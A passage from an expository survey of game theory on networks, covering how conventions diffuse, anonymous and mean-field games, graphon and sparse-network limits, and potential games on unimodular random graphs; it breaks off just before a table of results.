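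A convention spreads quickly on the square grid, which Ellison analysed in later work, even though q = 0.4 is above the grid's contagion threshold. Two mistakes at diagonally opposite corners of a square can lead the players at the other two corners to adopt the convention. The resulting block doesn't grow by itself, but a mistake next to one of its sides can lead another player along that side to adopt. The block can survive for a long time between these mistakes, so they don't have to happen at the same time.

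### Why well-connected networks can be slow

Montanari and Saberi (2008) showed in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* that adoption can be slow even when players have few neighbours, although Ellison's comparison might suggest otherwise. In their main model, players make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. As mistakes become rare, the time until everyone has adopted grows roughly like e^(2bΓ), where b measures how strongly players avoid mistakes and Γ is a barrier that depends on the network and on q.

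Suppose that players adopt one at a time. The height of the barrier at each stage is the number of links between adopters and non-adopters, minus (1 − 2q) times the adopters' total number of neighbours. The links represent the loss from being out of step, and the subtracted term represents the advantage of the risk-dominant action. Γ is the highest value reached under the order of adoption that keeps this maximum as low as possible, calculated for the slowest part of the network.

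On a ring with q = 0.4, the first adopter has two links to non-adopters, and subtracting 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 gives 1.6. Each further adopter next to the group lowers the value, so Γ is 1.6 however long the ring is. If 1,000 players all interact with each other, the value peaks at about 160,000, when about 400 have adopted. The difference is partly because a mistake loses a player more payoff when that player has 999 neighbours. Dividing by the number of neighbours gives 0.8 for the ring and about 160 for the fully connected population, and only the second figure grows with the population.

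The number of neighbours can't fully explain this, because two networks with four neighbours per player can behave in opposite ways. On a square grid, an L-by-L block of adopters has 4L links to outsiders, and subtracting 0.8L² gives 4L − 0.8L². This difference is largest when L is 2 or 3 and negative when L is greater than 5. Once chance has produced a large enough block, the block tends to keep growing, and the size required doesn't depend on the size of the population.

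A random network has no such blocks. Short cycles are rare, so a small connected group of s players typically has about 2s + 2 links to outsiders. Only 0.8s is subtracted from this, so the value keeps rising until a substantial fraction of the population has adopted. Γ is then at least proportional to the number of players, and the waiting time grows exponentially with it. Montanari and Saberi found the same for grids with many random long-distance links.

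Short paths between players would speed up the spread of anything that needs only one contact to pass on, such as a rumour. If q were 0.25 or less, one adopting neighbour out of four would be enough to make a player adopt, and a committed adopter's action would cross a random network much faster than a grid. With q = 0.4, a player needs two adopting neighbours, and long-distance links scatter the adopters among players who have only one.

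Cohesive groups have a different effect once players make mistakes. Morris notes that, by a result of Young's, adoption is then fast if everyone belongs to a small close-knit group, even if the groups are not linked. Suppose 1,000 players form 200 separate groups of five, with q = 0.4 as before. The convention cannot spread between groups, but two mistakes in the same round convert a group, and at ε = 0.01 this happens in each group about once in 1,000 rounds. Adoption is slowest in large groups with many internal links and few links to the rest of the network.

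*The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* gives an upper limit on the expected time until a chosen proportion of players has adopted the new action. The limit holds for any network, but it can't hold for every level of noise and every q, because random networks are exponentially slow when mistakes are rare and the new action's advantage is modest. A planner who doesn't know the network would therefore need to know how noisy people's choices are and how much better the new action is.

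### What depends on the rule players follow

Morris found that the timing of best responses does not affect whether an action can spread, except at borderline values of q. Players can revise together or one at a time, as long as everyone keeps getting chances to revise. Other changes to the behavioural rule matter more.

The prediction for a fully mixed population depends on mistakes being equally likely under both conventions. Weidenholzer uses the 101-player example to illustrate an objection by Bergin and Lipman. Players earn only 3 in the new convention, so they may be dissatisfied and experiment more. Suppose they make mistakes with probability ε there, but only ε² in the old convention. Leaving the old convention still takes 40 mistakes, but these are now as unlikely as 80 mistakes in the new one. Leaving the new convention takes only 60, so the population spends most of its time in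 the old one. On a large ring, the new action still prevails, because a few mistakes are enough to introduce it, while the number needed to remove it grows with the size of the ring.

Best responding favours the safe action over the one that gives everyone a higher payoff. The higher-payoff convention can win in several models where players instead copy whoever is doing well, and it can also win if players can move. In a model by Ely, players choose between two locations as well as two actions. If everyone starts at one location playing the safe action, one player who moves to the empty location and plays the higher-payoff action can attract all the others. Someone who then adopts the safe action drives neighbours away instead of converting them. If the locations have limited room, both conventions may survive.

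The agreement between local and global matching also need not hold in games with more than two actions. Weidenholzer describes a three-action game in which a large population settles on one action when any two players can be matched, and on another when players are arranged in a ring and interact only with their two neighbours.

### When players are unsure whether to coordinate

In all these models, players know the payoffs. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, studied players who don't know whether conditions are good enough for coordination to be worthwhile. A safe action always gives a payoff of 0. A risky action brings a gain if conditions are good and all the player's neighbours also take it, and a loss otherwise. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, a player takes the risky action only when they think a gain is at least 90% likely.

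Good and bad conditions are equally likely at first. Each player receives a private signal, "high" or "low", which is correct with probability, say, 0.8. Before acting, each player sees the signals of everyone within r steps. If r is large, every player can be almost certain about the conditions, but they must also be confident about what their neighbours will do.

When success requires the whole population to take part, players need a common belief. Everyone must think it at least 90% likely that conditions are good, at least 90% likely that everyone else thinks so, and so on without end. On a network, a weaker condition is enough. Rospuskova and colleagues call it network q-belief, where q is now the required probability. A player has network q-belief if it thinks there is a probability of at least q that conditions are good and all its neighbours also have network q-belief. The chain of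 beliefs passes only between neighbours, but it can still extend across the network.

On an infinite line the chain breaks, however large r is. With r = 100, each player sees 201 signals, and two adjacent players have 200 of them in common.

1. A player who sees only low signals plays safe.
2. Its neighbour sees all but one of those signals. If they are all low, the neighbour must allow at least a 20% chance that the missing one is low as well. That is too much risk for someone who needs 90% confidence, so the neighbour plays safe, even if its own extra signal is high.
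3. The next player along faces the same problem, again because of one missing signal. Repeating the step leads to a player who sees 201 high signals and still plays safe.

On a square grid, a player's neighbour sees 2r + 1 signals that the player doesn't, or 201 when r = 100. This makes coordination easier because the player can predict roughly what its neighbour has seen. When conditions are good, about 80% of those signals will be high, and large departures are unlikely. Rospuskova and colleagues proved that if r is large enough, the grid has an equilibrium in which each player very probably takes the risky action when conditions are good and the safe one when they are bad. In this equilibrium, players look for enough high signals both in total and in every sizeable region they might share with others.

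When players only need to break a tie, as in choosing which side of the road to drive on, those who communicate locally can coordinate more efficiently on a line than on a two-dimensional grid. Rospuskova and colleagues attribute this result to another 2026 paper, by Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz.

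## Mean-field and other global-interaction models compared

A graphical game is compact because each player has few neighbours. In a global-interaction model, every player may affect every other, but the model is still compact because this influence passes only through a summary of what the population does. For example, in a fully mixed population choosing between two conventions, each player responds only to the share of others who have adopted the new one.

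### Games in which only numbers matter

In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on which players choose it. Players may still have different payoff tables. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, gives the example of commuters who care only about how many others take each route but value travel time differently.

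With two actions and n players, the number of others choosing the first action ranges from 0 to n − 1, so each player's table has 2n entries. A 100-player game takes 20,000 numbers, compared with 1,600 for a graphical game with three neighbours per player and about 10^32 for the normal form. With k actions the total grows in proportion to n^k, as Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2008) point out in *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, so the format is compact only when there are few actions. Adding a third action raises the total for 100 players to about 1.5 million.

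Counting neighbours' actions can help when a player has many neighbours, which is when a graphical game's local tables are largest. The hub of a star with 99 outer players needs a local table of 2^100 entries, but in the shared-good game its payoff depends only on its own action and how many neighbours provide the good, so 200 entries are enough. The same game on the path A, B, C is not anonymous, because A benefits if B provides the good but not if C does.

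*On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (Chen, Durfee and Orfanou, 2014) describes two special families of anonymous games. In symmetric games, all players have the same payoff table. In congestion games, players choose resources such as roads, and the payoff from using a resource depends on how many players use it.

Suppose ten drivers choose between a road that takes two minutes for every car on it and another that always takes 11 minutes. They are in equilibrium when five take each road. Those on the first road need ten minutes each and would need 11 on the other, while a driver who switched to the first road would need 12 minutes instead of 11.

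Congestion games always have a pure equilibrium because they have a potential function. For a road network, this function is the sum, over all roads, of the road's travel time with one user, with two users, and so on up to the current number. When a driver switches routes, the sum changes by exactly as much as that driver's own travel time. Drivers who switch only to save time therefore keep lowering it and must eventually stop. The argument doesn't extend to all anonymous games, because players may react to the same numbers in opposite ways.

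In an aggregative game, payoffs depend on a player's own action and a single number, such as the sum or average of everyone's actions. A firm's profit may depend on its own output and the industry's total output, which sets the price. In other games, an average can leave out information that matters. Liu compares two cases, each with two opponents. In the first, each opponent chooses action A with probability 1/2. In the second, one always chooses A and the other never does. An average of one opponent chooses A in both cases, but both opponents choose it a quarter of the time in the first case and never in the second, which matters to a player who needs both to choose A.

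### The mean-field fixed point

An anonymous game describes a finite population exactly, while a mean-field game describes the limit as the population becomes infinite. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) similarly groups congestion games with graphical games as games with structured payoffs, and treats mean-field games separately as a population limit.

Two groups developed mean-field games independently. In the version in *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007), each of a very large number of players chooses its best strategy given information about the whole population, and that information results from everyone's choices. No single player can noticeably change the population, so each can take the population's behaviour as given.

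The simplest case is a game played once. Suppose every player's best response is 1 plus half the population's average action. If players expect an average of 0, they all choose 1, so the expectation is wrong. If they expect 1, they choose 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, they choose 1.75. The expectation is correct only if they expect an average of 2, because they then all choose 2.

Most mean-field games unfold over time, so players have to predict a whole path. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, solve them as follows:

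1. Guess how the distribution of players' states, such as their positions or wealth, will change over time.
2. Find the best plan for one player who takes that path as given.
3. Calculate the path that would result if everyone followed this plan, and check whether it matches the guess.

Step 2 is an optimisation problem with one decision-maker, which leads to the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman differential equation. Step 3 uses the McKean–Vlasov equation, which physicists developed for large numbers of interacting particles.

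Huang, Caines and Malhamé, in *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle* (2008), study a model that one can solve by hand. Each player steers a state that random shocks also move, and pays a cost for being away from a target and another for steering. Let the target be 1 plus half the population's average state, let the average start at 0, and let players discount future costs at a rate of 0.5. Both costs are squared and equally weighted. Players who expect the average to stay at 0 steer towards 1, and players who expect it to approach 1 steer towards 1.5. The only path that reproduces itself is

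m(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t/2)),

which reaches 1.26 at time 2 and then gradually approaches 2. In this example, each round of guessing and checking at least halves the largest error in the predicted path, so the guesses converge. The general method needs a similar contraction condition to guarantee a unique solution.

### Why the solution nearly works for N players

If N players follow the plan computed for an infinite population, the actual average will differ from the predicted one. When the players' shocks are independent, the difference is typically of order 1/√N, as with the share of heads in N coin tosses. A player who deviates from the plan also changes the average, but Huang and colleagues show that this moves every other player by at most order 1/N.

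A player's cost in the N-player game is therefore within C/√N of its cost in the infinite population, for some constant C, whether it follows the computed plan or any alternative. Since the plan is optimal in the infinite population, a player who switches to an alternative in the N-player game can lower its cost by at most 2C/√N, which is C/√N for the error in each plan's cost. The plan is thus an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order 1/√N.

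This argument assumes that costs and movements respond smoothly to other players' states, and that each player has only a small influence on any other. If there are several types of player, the error also includes the difference between the actual and assumed shares of each type. For example, if the model assumes that 1,000 players are split evenly between two types but the actual split is 520 to 480, this adds a term proportional to 0.02, while 1/√N is about 0.03. In the general result, a deviating player may base its actions on the time and its own state. For some forms of cost, Huang and colleagues also allow it to observe everyone else.

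Shocks that affect every player do not average out, so the predicted path must depend on them. *Infinite-Dimensional LQ Mean Field Games with Common Noise* (2026) proves that the error can still be of order 1/√N in one class of models with such shocks, again under a contraction condition.

Other models have weaker guarantees. *Probabilistic approach to finite state mean field games* (2017) obtains an error of C/√N under strong assumptions, but under weaker ones shows only that the error vanishes as the number of players N grows. *Discrete-time mean field games with risk averse-agents* (2020) guarantees an error that shrinks like N^(−1/(2d)) when each player's state consists of d numbers and d is at least 3. When d = 3, halving this guaranteed error takes 64 times as many players, compared with four times as many for an error of order 1/√N.

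The actual error can also be much smaller than 1/√N. In the one-shot example, suppose payoffs have the quadratic form used earlier for linear best responses, and players' baselines are independent, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Under the mean-field plan, each player chooses its baseline plus 1. With 1,000 players, the others' average action typically differs from 2 by about 0.03. A player who could see this difference would adjust its action by half of it and gain only 0.000125 on average, because a quadratic payoff is nearly flat around its peak.

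### The same shock on a ring and in a population

Now let every baseline be 1 again. On the ring with β = 0.25, each player gives a total weight of 0.5 to its two neighbours. In a fully mixed population of 1,000, let each player instead give a weight of 0.5 to the average of the other 999. Everyone chooses 2 in both cases.

Raising one player's baseline by 1 also raises the total by 2 in both cases, because each unit of extra action leads others to add half a unit. But the change is distributed very differently:

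| Change in action | Ring of 1,000 players | Fully mixed population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The player whose baseline rises | 1.155 | 1.0005 |
| A player one step away | 0.309 | 0.001 |
| A player six steps away | 0.0004 | 0.001 |
| Everyone together | 2 | 2 |

Everyone in the mixed population is one step from everyone else, so the two middle rows are the same for that population. On the ring, the ten nearest players respond more than they would in the mixed population, and the other 989 respond less.

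In the infinite population, one player's baseline has no effect on the average, so a player whose baseline rises by 1 raises its action by exactly 1 and nobody else moves. With 1,000 players, this is accurate to about 0.001 for each player, but it implies a total change of 1 instead of 2 because it leaves out the small responses of the other 999. To get the correct total, one can treat the shock as a rise of 0.001 in the average baseline, which raises the average action by 0.002 and the total by 2.

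On a star, the population average can be misleading even without a shock. Suppose a hub and three outer players each choose 1 plus a third of the sum of their neighbours' actions. The hub gives the others a total weight of 1 and each outer player gives the hub a weight of 1/3, so the average weight across the four players is 0.5. A model in which everyone responds to the population average with that weight predicts that everyone will choose 2, but the hub chooses 3 and the outer players choose 2, for an average of 2.25.

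The error is much larger in a star with nine outer players. If the coefficient is 5/18, the average weight is still 0.5, but the hub chooses about 11.5 and each outer player about 4.2, for an average of about 4.9. The hub responds most, and all the other players respond to it, so their responses reinforce each other.

If players respond with a weight of 0.5 to the average, not the sum, of their neighbours' actions, and baselines are 1, everyone chooses 2, as predicted, on any network where each player has at least one neighbour. But a shock to the hub can still have a much larger effect than a shock to one player in the mixed population. In a star of 1,000 players, raising the hub's baseline by 1 raises its action by 1.33 and each outer player's by 0.67, so the total rises by about 667, compared with 2 in the mixed population.

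### Computing equilibria from counts

When individual players have little influence, an anonymous game has a nearly exact equilibrium in which no player randomises. Suppose 500 players want to choose the same side of a coin as most others, and another 500 want to differ. Each player's payoff is the share of the other 999 that it matches or differs from, whichever it wants. No pure equilibrium exists. If more than half choose one side, the players who want to match all prefer that side and the others all prefer the opposite side, which brings the split back to 500 each. At an even split, each player who wants to match sees 499 others on its own side and 500 on the other, so it would rather switch, but switching gains it only 1/999.

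Two players in a matching-pennies conflict on a sparse network can gain much more by switching. This difference explains a general result in *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2007). Every anonymous game with s actions has an approximate pure equilibrium whose error is at most proportional to s²λ, where λ measures how much one player's change of action can alter another's payoff, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it. For games with two actions, Chen and colleagues cite a result by Babichenko that a best-reply process reaches an approximate pure equilibrium in about n log n steps.

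Liu stresses that anonymity doesn't by itself limit how much one player can affect another. One more commuter on a road might push it over a threshold and change another commuter's payoff from 1 to 0. A pure strategy profile may then be far from equilibrium, so players may need to randomise.

Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave an approximation scheme that covers these games too. The algorithm considers only probabilities that are multiples of a small fraction. They proved that one can round every player's probabilities to such multiples so that the distribution of the counts changes by a small amount that doesn't depend on the number of players. The rounding therefore stays accurate even in a large population where everyone affects everyone.

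Since only counts matter, the algorithm can go through the possible numbers of players using each rounded strategy. With 100 players, two actions and probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.1, there are about 5 × 10^13 ways to divide the players among the 11 strategies, compared with 10^104 ways to assign a strategy to each player separately. For each division, the algorithm finds which strategies each player would accept, then uses a standard network-flow method to look for an assignment with those counts that gives every player an acceptable strategy.

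Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed ε and number of actions. In sparse graphical games, by contrast, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even for some constant ε. They acknowledge that their algorithm is too slow to use, because the exponent of its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions. They see it mainly as evidence that a large and important class of games avoids the general hardness result.

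Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart improved the accuracy in *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016). For n players and a fixed number of actions, their algorithm achieves an error of n^(−a) in polynomial time for any fixed a below 1. With 1,000 players and a = 0.9, the error is about 0.002.

Liu proved in October 2026 that finding an equilibrium with an error of 1/n takes more than polynomial time with three actions, if End of the Line takes close to exponential time. Without that assumption, Chen and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium with an exponentially small error is PPAD-complete with seven actions, and Liu reduced the number of actions to two.

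These proofs must make a game based on counts behave like a game between particular neighbours. Swapping two players' strategies leaves the distribution of counts unchanged, so no payoff table can single out a player directly. Chen and colleagues tell players apart by their probabilities. The first player chooses one of two particular actions with a total probability of about 1/N, the second with about 1/N², and so on, where N is a very large number. Payoffs based on counts can then isolate one player's choice between the two actions. The later players' probabilities are so small that the construction needs extremely precise payoffs, which is why it proves hardness only for tiny errors.

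### Combining local and global effects

Many situations have both kinds of interaction. For example, a household may care what its neighbours do and also about a price that depends on everybody. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou extend their scheme to "semi-anonymous" games, in which players are divided into families. Each family is a small graphical game, but its members also care how many players of each type in the whole population choose each action. The scheme still runs in polynomial time if the number of types is fixed, nobody has more than a fixed number of neighbours, and no family has more than about log n members. Without the limit on family size, the problem is PPAD-complete, since one large family could contain a hard graphical game.

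Ramezanpour and colleagues add a global term to a graphical game with two actions, +1 and −1. A player who chooses s gets its local payoff plus h·s·m, where m is the average of all players' actions. The term favours joining the majority if h is positive and the minority if h is negative.

Suppose that in every situation one action has a local payoff of 1 and the other 0. In a large population, a player who switches from the locally better action loses 1 and gains at most about 2|h·m| from the global term. Every equilibrium of the local game therefore remains an equilibrium if h is between −1/2 and 1/2. At h = 1 or h = −1, a local equilibrium remains one only if fewer than about 75% of the players choose the same action. Once h exceeds about 1/2, everyone choosing the same action is also an equilibrium, whatever the local payoffs.

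Ramezanpour and colleagues find equilibria by combining message passing with the mean-field method. They treat the average as a fixed number, solve the resulting local game, and require its solution to have that same average. On a tree, they can also solve the game exactly in polynomial time by including a running count of actions in the messages. When the local game was a version of the shared-good game, simple best responding easily found equilibria for positive h, even with 10,000 players, but did not converge for negative h.

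Another approach keeps the network but replaces each player's neighbours by their expected average. In the 2008 paper by Huang and colleagues, player i gives player j a weight w_ij, and each player's weights add up to 1. The mean-field method still works if the sum of squared weights,

Σ_j w_ij²,

tends to zero for every player as the population grows, and if the weights approach a stable pattern. For a player with d equally weighted neighbours, the sum is 1/d. It therefore stays at 1/2 on a ring, however long the ring is.

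The sum measures how much independent shocks to a player's neighbours fail to cancel out. In the example with random baselines, the average gain from seeing what the others do is one eighth of this sum. The gain is 0.0625 on the ring, 500 times as large as in the mixed population of 1,000.

Influence can fade with distance and still be spread widely enough. Huang and colleagues consider players on a line, with weights proportional to 1/distance^λ, and show that the condition holds for λ between 0 and 1. For a player in the middle of 1,000, the sum of squared weights at λ = 1 is about 0.018, the same as for 56 equally weighted neighbours. At λ = 2, which is outside their range, the sum stays near 0.2 however long the line is, the same as for five equally weighted neighbours.

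A mean-field model with groups keeps some of the network's structure without representing individual links. Each player responds to the average of every group, with weights that depend on the player's own group. Graphons extend this idea to a continuum of positions in a dense network.

### Choosing a model

The models need different information and suit different kinds of influence:

| | Graphical game | Anonymous game | Mean-field game |
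|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Links and a local payoff table for each player | A payoff table by counts for each player | Payoffs and initial distribution for each type |
| Influence it can describe | Particular neighbours | Numbers choosing each action, including sharp thresholds | Smooth effects of the population's distribution |
| Growth in size with n players | In proportion to n, for a fixed degree | Like n^k, for k actions | None |

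Degree is a useful first check, but it should account for each neighbour's weight. A player with 100 contacts who follows only two of them is closer to a player on a ring than to one in a mixed population. In the example with random baselines, the average gain from seeing others' actions falls below 0.01 with about 13 equally weighted neighbours and below 0.001 with 125.

A single population average can give wrong predictions, even when every player has many neighbours, if different kinds of player interact mainly with their own kind. Suppose 1,000 players form two separate groups of 500, with baselines of 1 in one group and 3 in the other, and each player responds with a weight of 0.5 to the average of its own group. Members of the first group choose 2 and members of the second choose 6. The population average of 4 would lead to predictions of 3 and 5. Using one average per group fixes this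 without requiring knowledge of who is linked to whom. Differences in taste alone are less of a problem, since anonymous games allow every player its own payoff table and mean-field games can have several types.

A global model is also risky when one player can noticeably affect many others, as the hub of the star can, or near a threshold, where one more participant can change everybody's payoff. An anonymous game can describe a threshold exactly, but the usual mean-field error bounds don't apply in that case.

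The choice of model also depends on the question. If every player's baseline rises by 0.1, everyone's action rises by 0.2 both on the ring and in the mixed population, so an economist studying a uniform subsidy doesn't need to know the links, but would need them to predict which players will respond to a subsidy for one player. Huang and colleagues make a similar point about vaccination. People might judge their risk of infection roughly from coverage across the population, but the choices of their close friends and colleagues affect them much more. A model based on overall coverage may be good enough to predict national demand for a vaccine, but it can't show which circles of friends will remain unprotected.

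## Approximating very large networks: dense and sparse limits

An economist studying a million players will rarely know every link between them. One option is to study a limit, a simpler object that networks of the same kind approach as they grow. Its equilibrium can then approximate that of the game on any large network of that kind.

The right limit depends on whether degree grows with the population. If each student befriends a tenth of the school, students in larger schools have more friends, and each friend matters less. Houses along a road each have two neighbours however long the road becomes, so each neighbour matters as much as before.

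### Graphon games

Parise and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Graphon games*, give an example with two communities. A quarter of the players are red and the rest are blue. Two players are linked with probability 0.8 if they have the same colour and 0.1 if they don't. Each player's best response is 1 plus 0.8/N times the sum of its neighbours' actions, where N is the total number of players.

To describe the limit, give each player a position between 0 and 1, with the red players between 0 and 0.25. The graphon W(x, y) is the probability of a link between players at positions x and y, so here it is 0.8 within a community and 0.1 across. The graphon game has a player at every position, and its equilibrium condition is

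s(x) = 1 + 0.8 ∫ W(x, y) s(y) dy,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Each player responds to everyone's actions, weighted by the graphon. All red players face the same integral, and so do all blue players, which leaves two equations:

- red = 1 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.8 × red + 0.75 × 0.1 × blue)
- blue = 1 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 0.1 × red + 0.75 × 0.8 × blue)

Red players choose about 1.33 and blue players about 1.97. Blue players do more because they have more neighbours.

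In an actual network with these link probabilities, players of the same colour have different neighbours and so choose different amounts. Chance variation in a red player's own links typically shifts its action by about 0.12 with 16 players and 0.03 with 250. Parise and Ozdaglar proved that the equilibrium of a large random network is very probably close to that of the graphon game, under conditions that make the equilibrium unique.

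A planner therefore doesn't need to know the links. Raising a blue player's baseline by 1 adds about 1.97 to total action, compared with 1.33 for a red player, so a planner who wants to increase the total should subsidise blue players. Parise and Ozdaglar show that policies based on the graphon are almost optimal in large networks. The players don't need to know the links either. If they know only the graphon, the graphon equilibrium is still approximately an equilibrium. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) considers a planner who doesn't know the graphon but can observe one network.

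In another of Parise and Ozdaglar's examples, players' positions are random points along a street instead of communities. The players are homeowners who care more about how nearby houses look than about distant ones, and those in the middle put in the most effort. The street stays the same length as homeowners are added, so each has more close neighbours.

### Graphon mean-field games

Caines and Huang (2020), in *Graphon Mean Field Games and the GMFG Equations*, extend the idea to players whose states change over time. Each node holds a cluster of players, and both the number of nodes and the cluster sizes grow. A player responds to the average of its own cluster and to a graphon-weighted average over the other clusters.

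The solution is a fixed point, as in an ordinary mean-field game, but each position has its own population path and best plan. If the graphon is zero, the players in each cluster play an ordinary mean-field game among themselves.

Caines and Huang proved that these plans form an ε-Nash equilibrium in large finite networks, but the result depends on the definition of convergence to a graphon. The usual measure, the cut norm, is the largest difference between the network and the graphon in the total weight of links from one group of players to another, as a share of all pairs. Deleting every link of one player among 1,000 changes this by at most about 0.002, but leaves that player with no neighbours to respond to. Caines and Huang therefore also require each node's own links to approach the graphon.

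The result in *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time* (Amini, Cao and colleagues, 2026) needs only the cut norm, but its guarantee may exclude a small share of players. In the model, players move between a finite number of states in discrete time steps, and others' states and actions can affect them. In a finite game, player i of N uses the equilibrium policy for position i/N. For any ε and p above 0, if N is large enough, at least a share 1 − p of the players can gain no more than ε by switching policies. This is the same kind of guarantee as the weak equilibria in the hardness results, where a small fraction of players may be dissatisfied.

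The theorem doesn't specify how large N must be. It also requires a continuous graphon, so it doesn't cover the two-community example, where the graphon jumps at position 0.25.

When players are averse to risk, it is harder to prove that strategies computed from the limit are an approximate equilibrium in a large finite network. *Risk-sensitive linear-quadratic-Gaussian graphon mean-field games* (2026) uses the exponential of each player's cost, which gives heavy weight to rare, large departures from the predicted path. The usual bounds on the average squared error are not enough, so the proof has to bound the exponential of the error instead.

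### Why the graphon of a sparse network is zero

To draw a network of N players as a graphon, divide a unit square into N × N cells and shade the cell in row i and column j if i and j are neighbours. If each player has at most D neighbours, at most N·D cells are shaded. Each cell has an area of 1/N², so the total shaded area is at most D/N. With four neighbours per player, the shaded area is 0.004 for 1,000 players and 0.000004 for a million. As N grows with D fixed, the graphon converges to zero, so players have no effect on each other in the limiting graphon game.

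Rings, square grids and random networks of fixed degree all have this limit, even though a convention can spread quickly on a grid and extremely slowly on a random network with the same degree. Dividing the neighbours' total by the player's degree instead of N stops their influence from vanishing, but it doesn't make the graphon informative. With four neighbours, for example, each keeps a quarter of the weight, and their average stays random however large the population is.

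### What a typical player sees

A limit for sparse networks must preserve individual neighbours. Suppose we pick a player at random and record the network within k steps of that player. If, for every k, the probability of each possible result converges as the networks grow, the sequence has a local limit. This limit is a network, usually infinite and possibly random, with one player marked as the root.

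On a ring with more than 2k + 1 players, the players within k steps of any player form a path of 2k + 1 with that player in the middle, so the local limit as the ring grows is an infinite path. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, about 96% of players are at least ten steps from the border, and the local limit for growing grids is the infinite grid.

Now suppose each player has four neighbours and the network is otherwise random. The expected number of triangles is about 3³/6 = 4.5, however many players there are. On average, then, at most about 13.5 players belong to a triangle, which is 1.35% of a network of 1,000 players but only 0.00135% of a network of a million. The expected number of cycles of any other fixed length also stays bounded as the network grows. A typical player in a large network therefore has no short cycles nearby, and has four neighbours, 12 players two steps away, 36 three steps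 away and so on. The local limit is the infinite tree in which everyone has four neighbours.

Finite pieces of that tree would be a poor substitute for the random network. Finite connected groups of nodes have so many links to the rest of the tree that cutting it into such groups removes more than half of its links, whereas cutting the infinite grid into 100-by-100 squares removes only 1%.

Some networks, such as a growing star, have no useful limit of either kind. A random player in the star is almost always an outer one, two steps from every other outer player through the hub. The hub's degree grows without bound, so the star has no local limit. Its graphon limit is zero.

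### Equilibria along a sparse sequence

Neuman and Tuschmann proved that if a sequence of networks, together with the players' random processes, has a local limit, then the equilibrium behaviour of a random player and those around it approaches the equilibrium behaviour around the root in the infinite game. They proved this under the same contraction condition they use to show that effects fade with distance.

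The proof uses the same rounds of responses as before. After k rounds, a player's plan depends only on what lies within k steps of that player, and for large k the plan is close to equilibrium whatever the size of the network. If two networks look alike within that distance of their central players, those players' equilibrium actions must therefore be close.

The local limit can matter even when the average action doesn't depend on the network. Suppose players respond with a weight of 0.5 to the average of their neighbours, and have independent baselines with mean 1 and variance 1. The expected action is then 2 on all the networks below, but the spread differs:

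| Large network | Variance of a player's action |
|---|---|
| Ring | 1.54 |
| Square grid | 1.25 |
| Random, four neighbours each | 1.23 |
| Degree growing without limit | 1 |

When a player has few neighbours, its action depends noticeably on their particular baselines. The player's own baseline affects its action both directly and through its neighbours' responses. The grid and the random network differ slightly because influence can also return to a player around the grid's squares.

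Neuman and Tuschmann prove two versions of the result. One requires the mix of pictures that players see to converge only when averaged over the randomness in the network. For example, if a coin decides whether all the players form a ring or a grid, the average converges to an even mixture of the two, although no single network contains both. The other version requires nearly every large network in the sequence to show the same mix of pictures, and implies that nearly every one also shows the same mix of actions. An economist who has only one network needs this stronger version.

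### A potential for infinitely many players

In *Potential Games on Unimodular Random Graphs*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2026) require a potential function rather than contraction. On an infinite network, the usual potential would be a sum over infinitely many players, so they use a random player's average contribution. This is the player's private cost plus half the interaction cost on each of its links, because every link belongs to two players.

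On the ring with β = 0.25 and baselines of 1, let everyone choose x and count cost as negative payoff. The private cost is x²/2 − x and the two links together cost −0.5x². Taking half of the link cost gives a potential of

x²/2 − x − 0.25x² = 0.25x² − x,

which is lowest at x = 2, the equilibrium action. Counting the links in full would give −x, which has no minimum, because each player would then take account of the benefit to its neighbours.

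The factor of one half works because of the mass-transport principle. If players send amounts to each other by a rule that depends only on the network, a random player sends as much on average as it receives. This holds in finite networks because everything sent is received, and local limits inherit it. Random networks with this property are called unimodular. In such networks, when players change their actions, a random player's link costs change on average as much through its neighbours' actions as through its own. Half of each effect therefore adds up to the full effect of players' own actions on their own costs.

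In this model, players in identical network positions must choose the same action. After accounting for symmetry, a 1,000-by-1,000 grid has 125,250 different positions, but an infinite grid has only one. On the infinite grid, the problem therefore reduces to choosing one action for a representative player, as in a mean-field game.

If each player's cost is convex in its own action, any minimiser of the potential is a Nash equilibrium. If the potential is convex, any Nash equilibrium is also a minimiser. Neuman and Tuschmann also proved that, for a fixed rule assigning actions to places, the potential converges along a locally convergent sequence. This result alone doesn't prove that the equilibria converge.

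The potential may not have a minimiser. Suppose each player on a ring minimises half the sum of the squared differences between its action and its two neighbours' actions, minus its own action. Each player's best action is then 0.5 above its neighbours' average, which is impossible for all players at once on a finite ring. If everyone chooses x, the potential is −x, which falls without bound as x grows.

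### One game in both regimes

In *A case study on stochastic games on large graphs*, Lacker and Soret (2020) solved the same game for networks where players have few neighbours and for networks where they have many. Each player steers its position, which random shocks also move. The game penalizes steering and, at the end, each player's squared distance from its neighbours' average position.

In equilibrium, players respond to everyone's position, because their neighbours will try to stay close to their own neighbours, and so on. Lacker and Soret found an almost explicit solution for networks that look the same from every player's position, such as rings. The network affects a player's behaviour only through the eigenvalues of the matrix that averages over neighbours. As the population grows, the distribution of these eigenvalues shrinks to a single point if and only if degree grows without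 limit. The mean-field solution then becomes exact in the limit, and its error in variance and cost is at most a constant divided by degree. This holds even when degree grows much more slowly than the population N, for example like √N, although the graphon is then zero.

If the cost weights, the size of the shocks and the length of the game all equal 1, their formulas give these values:

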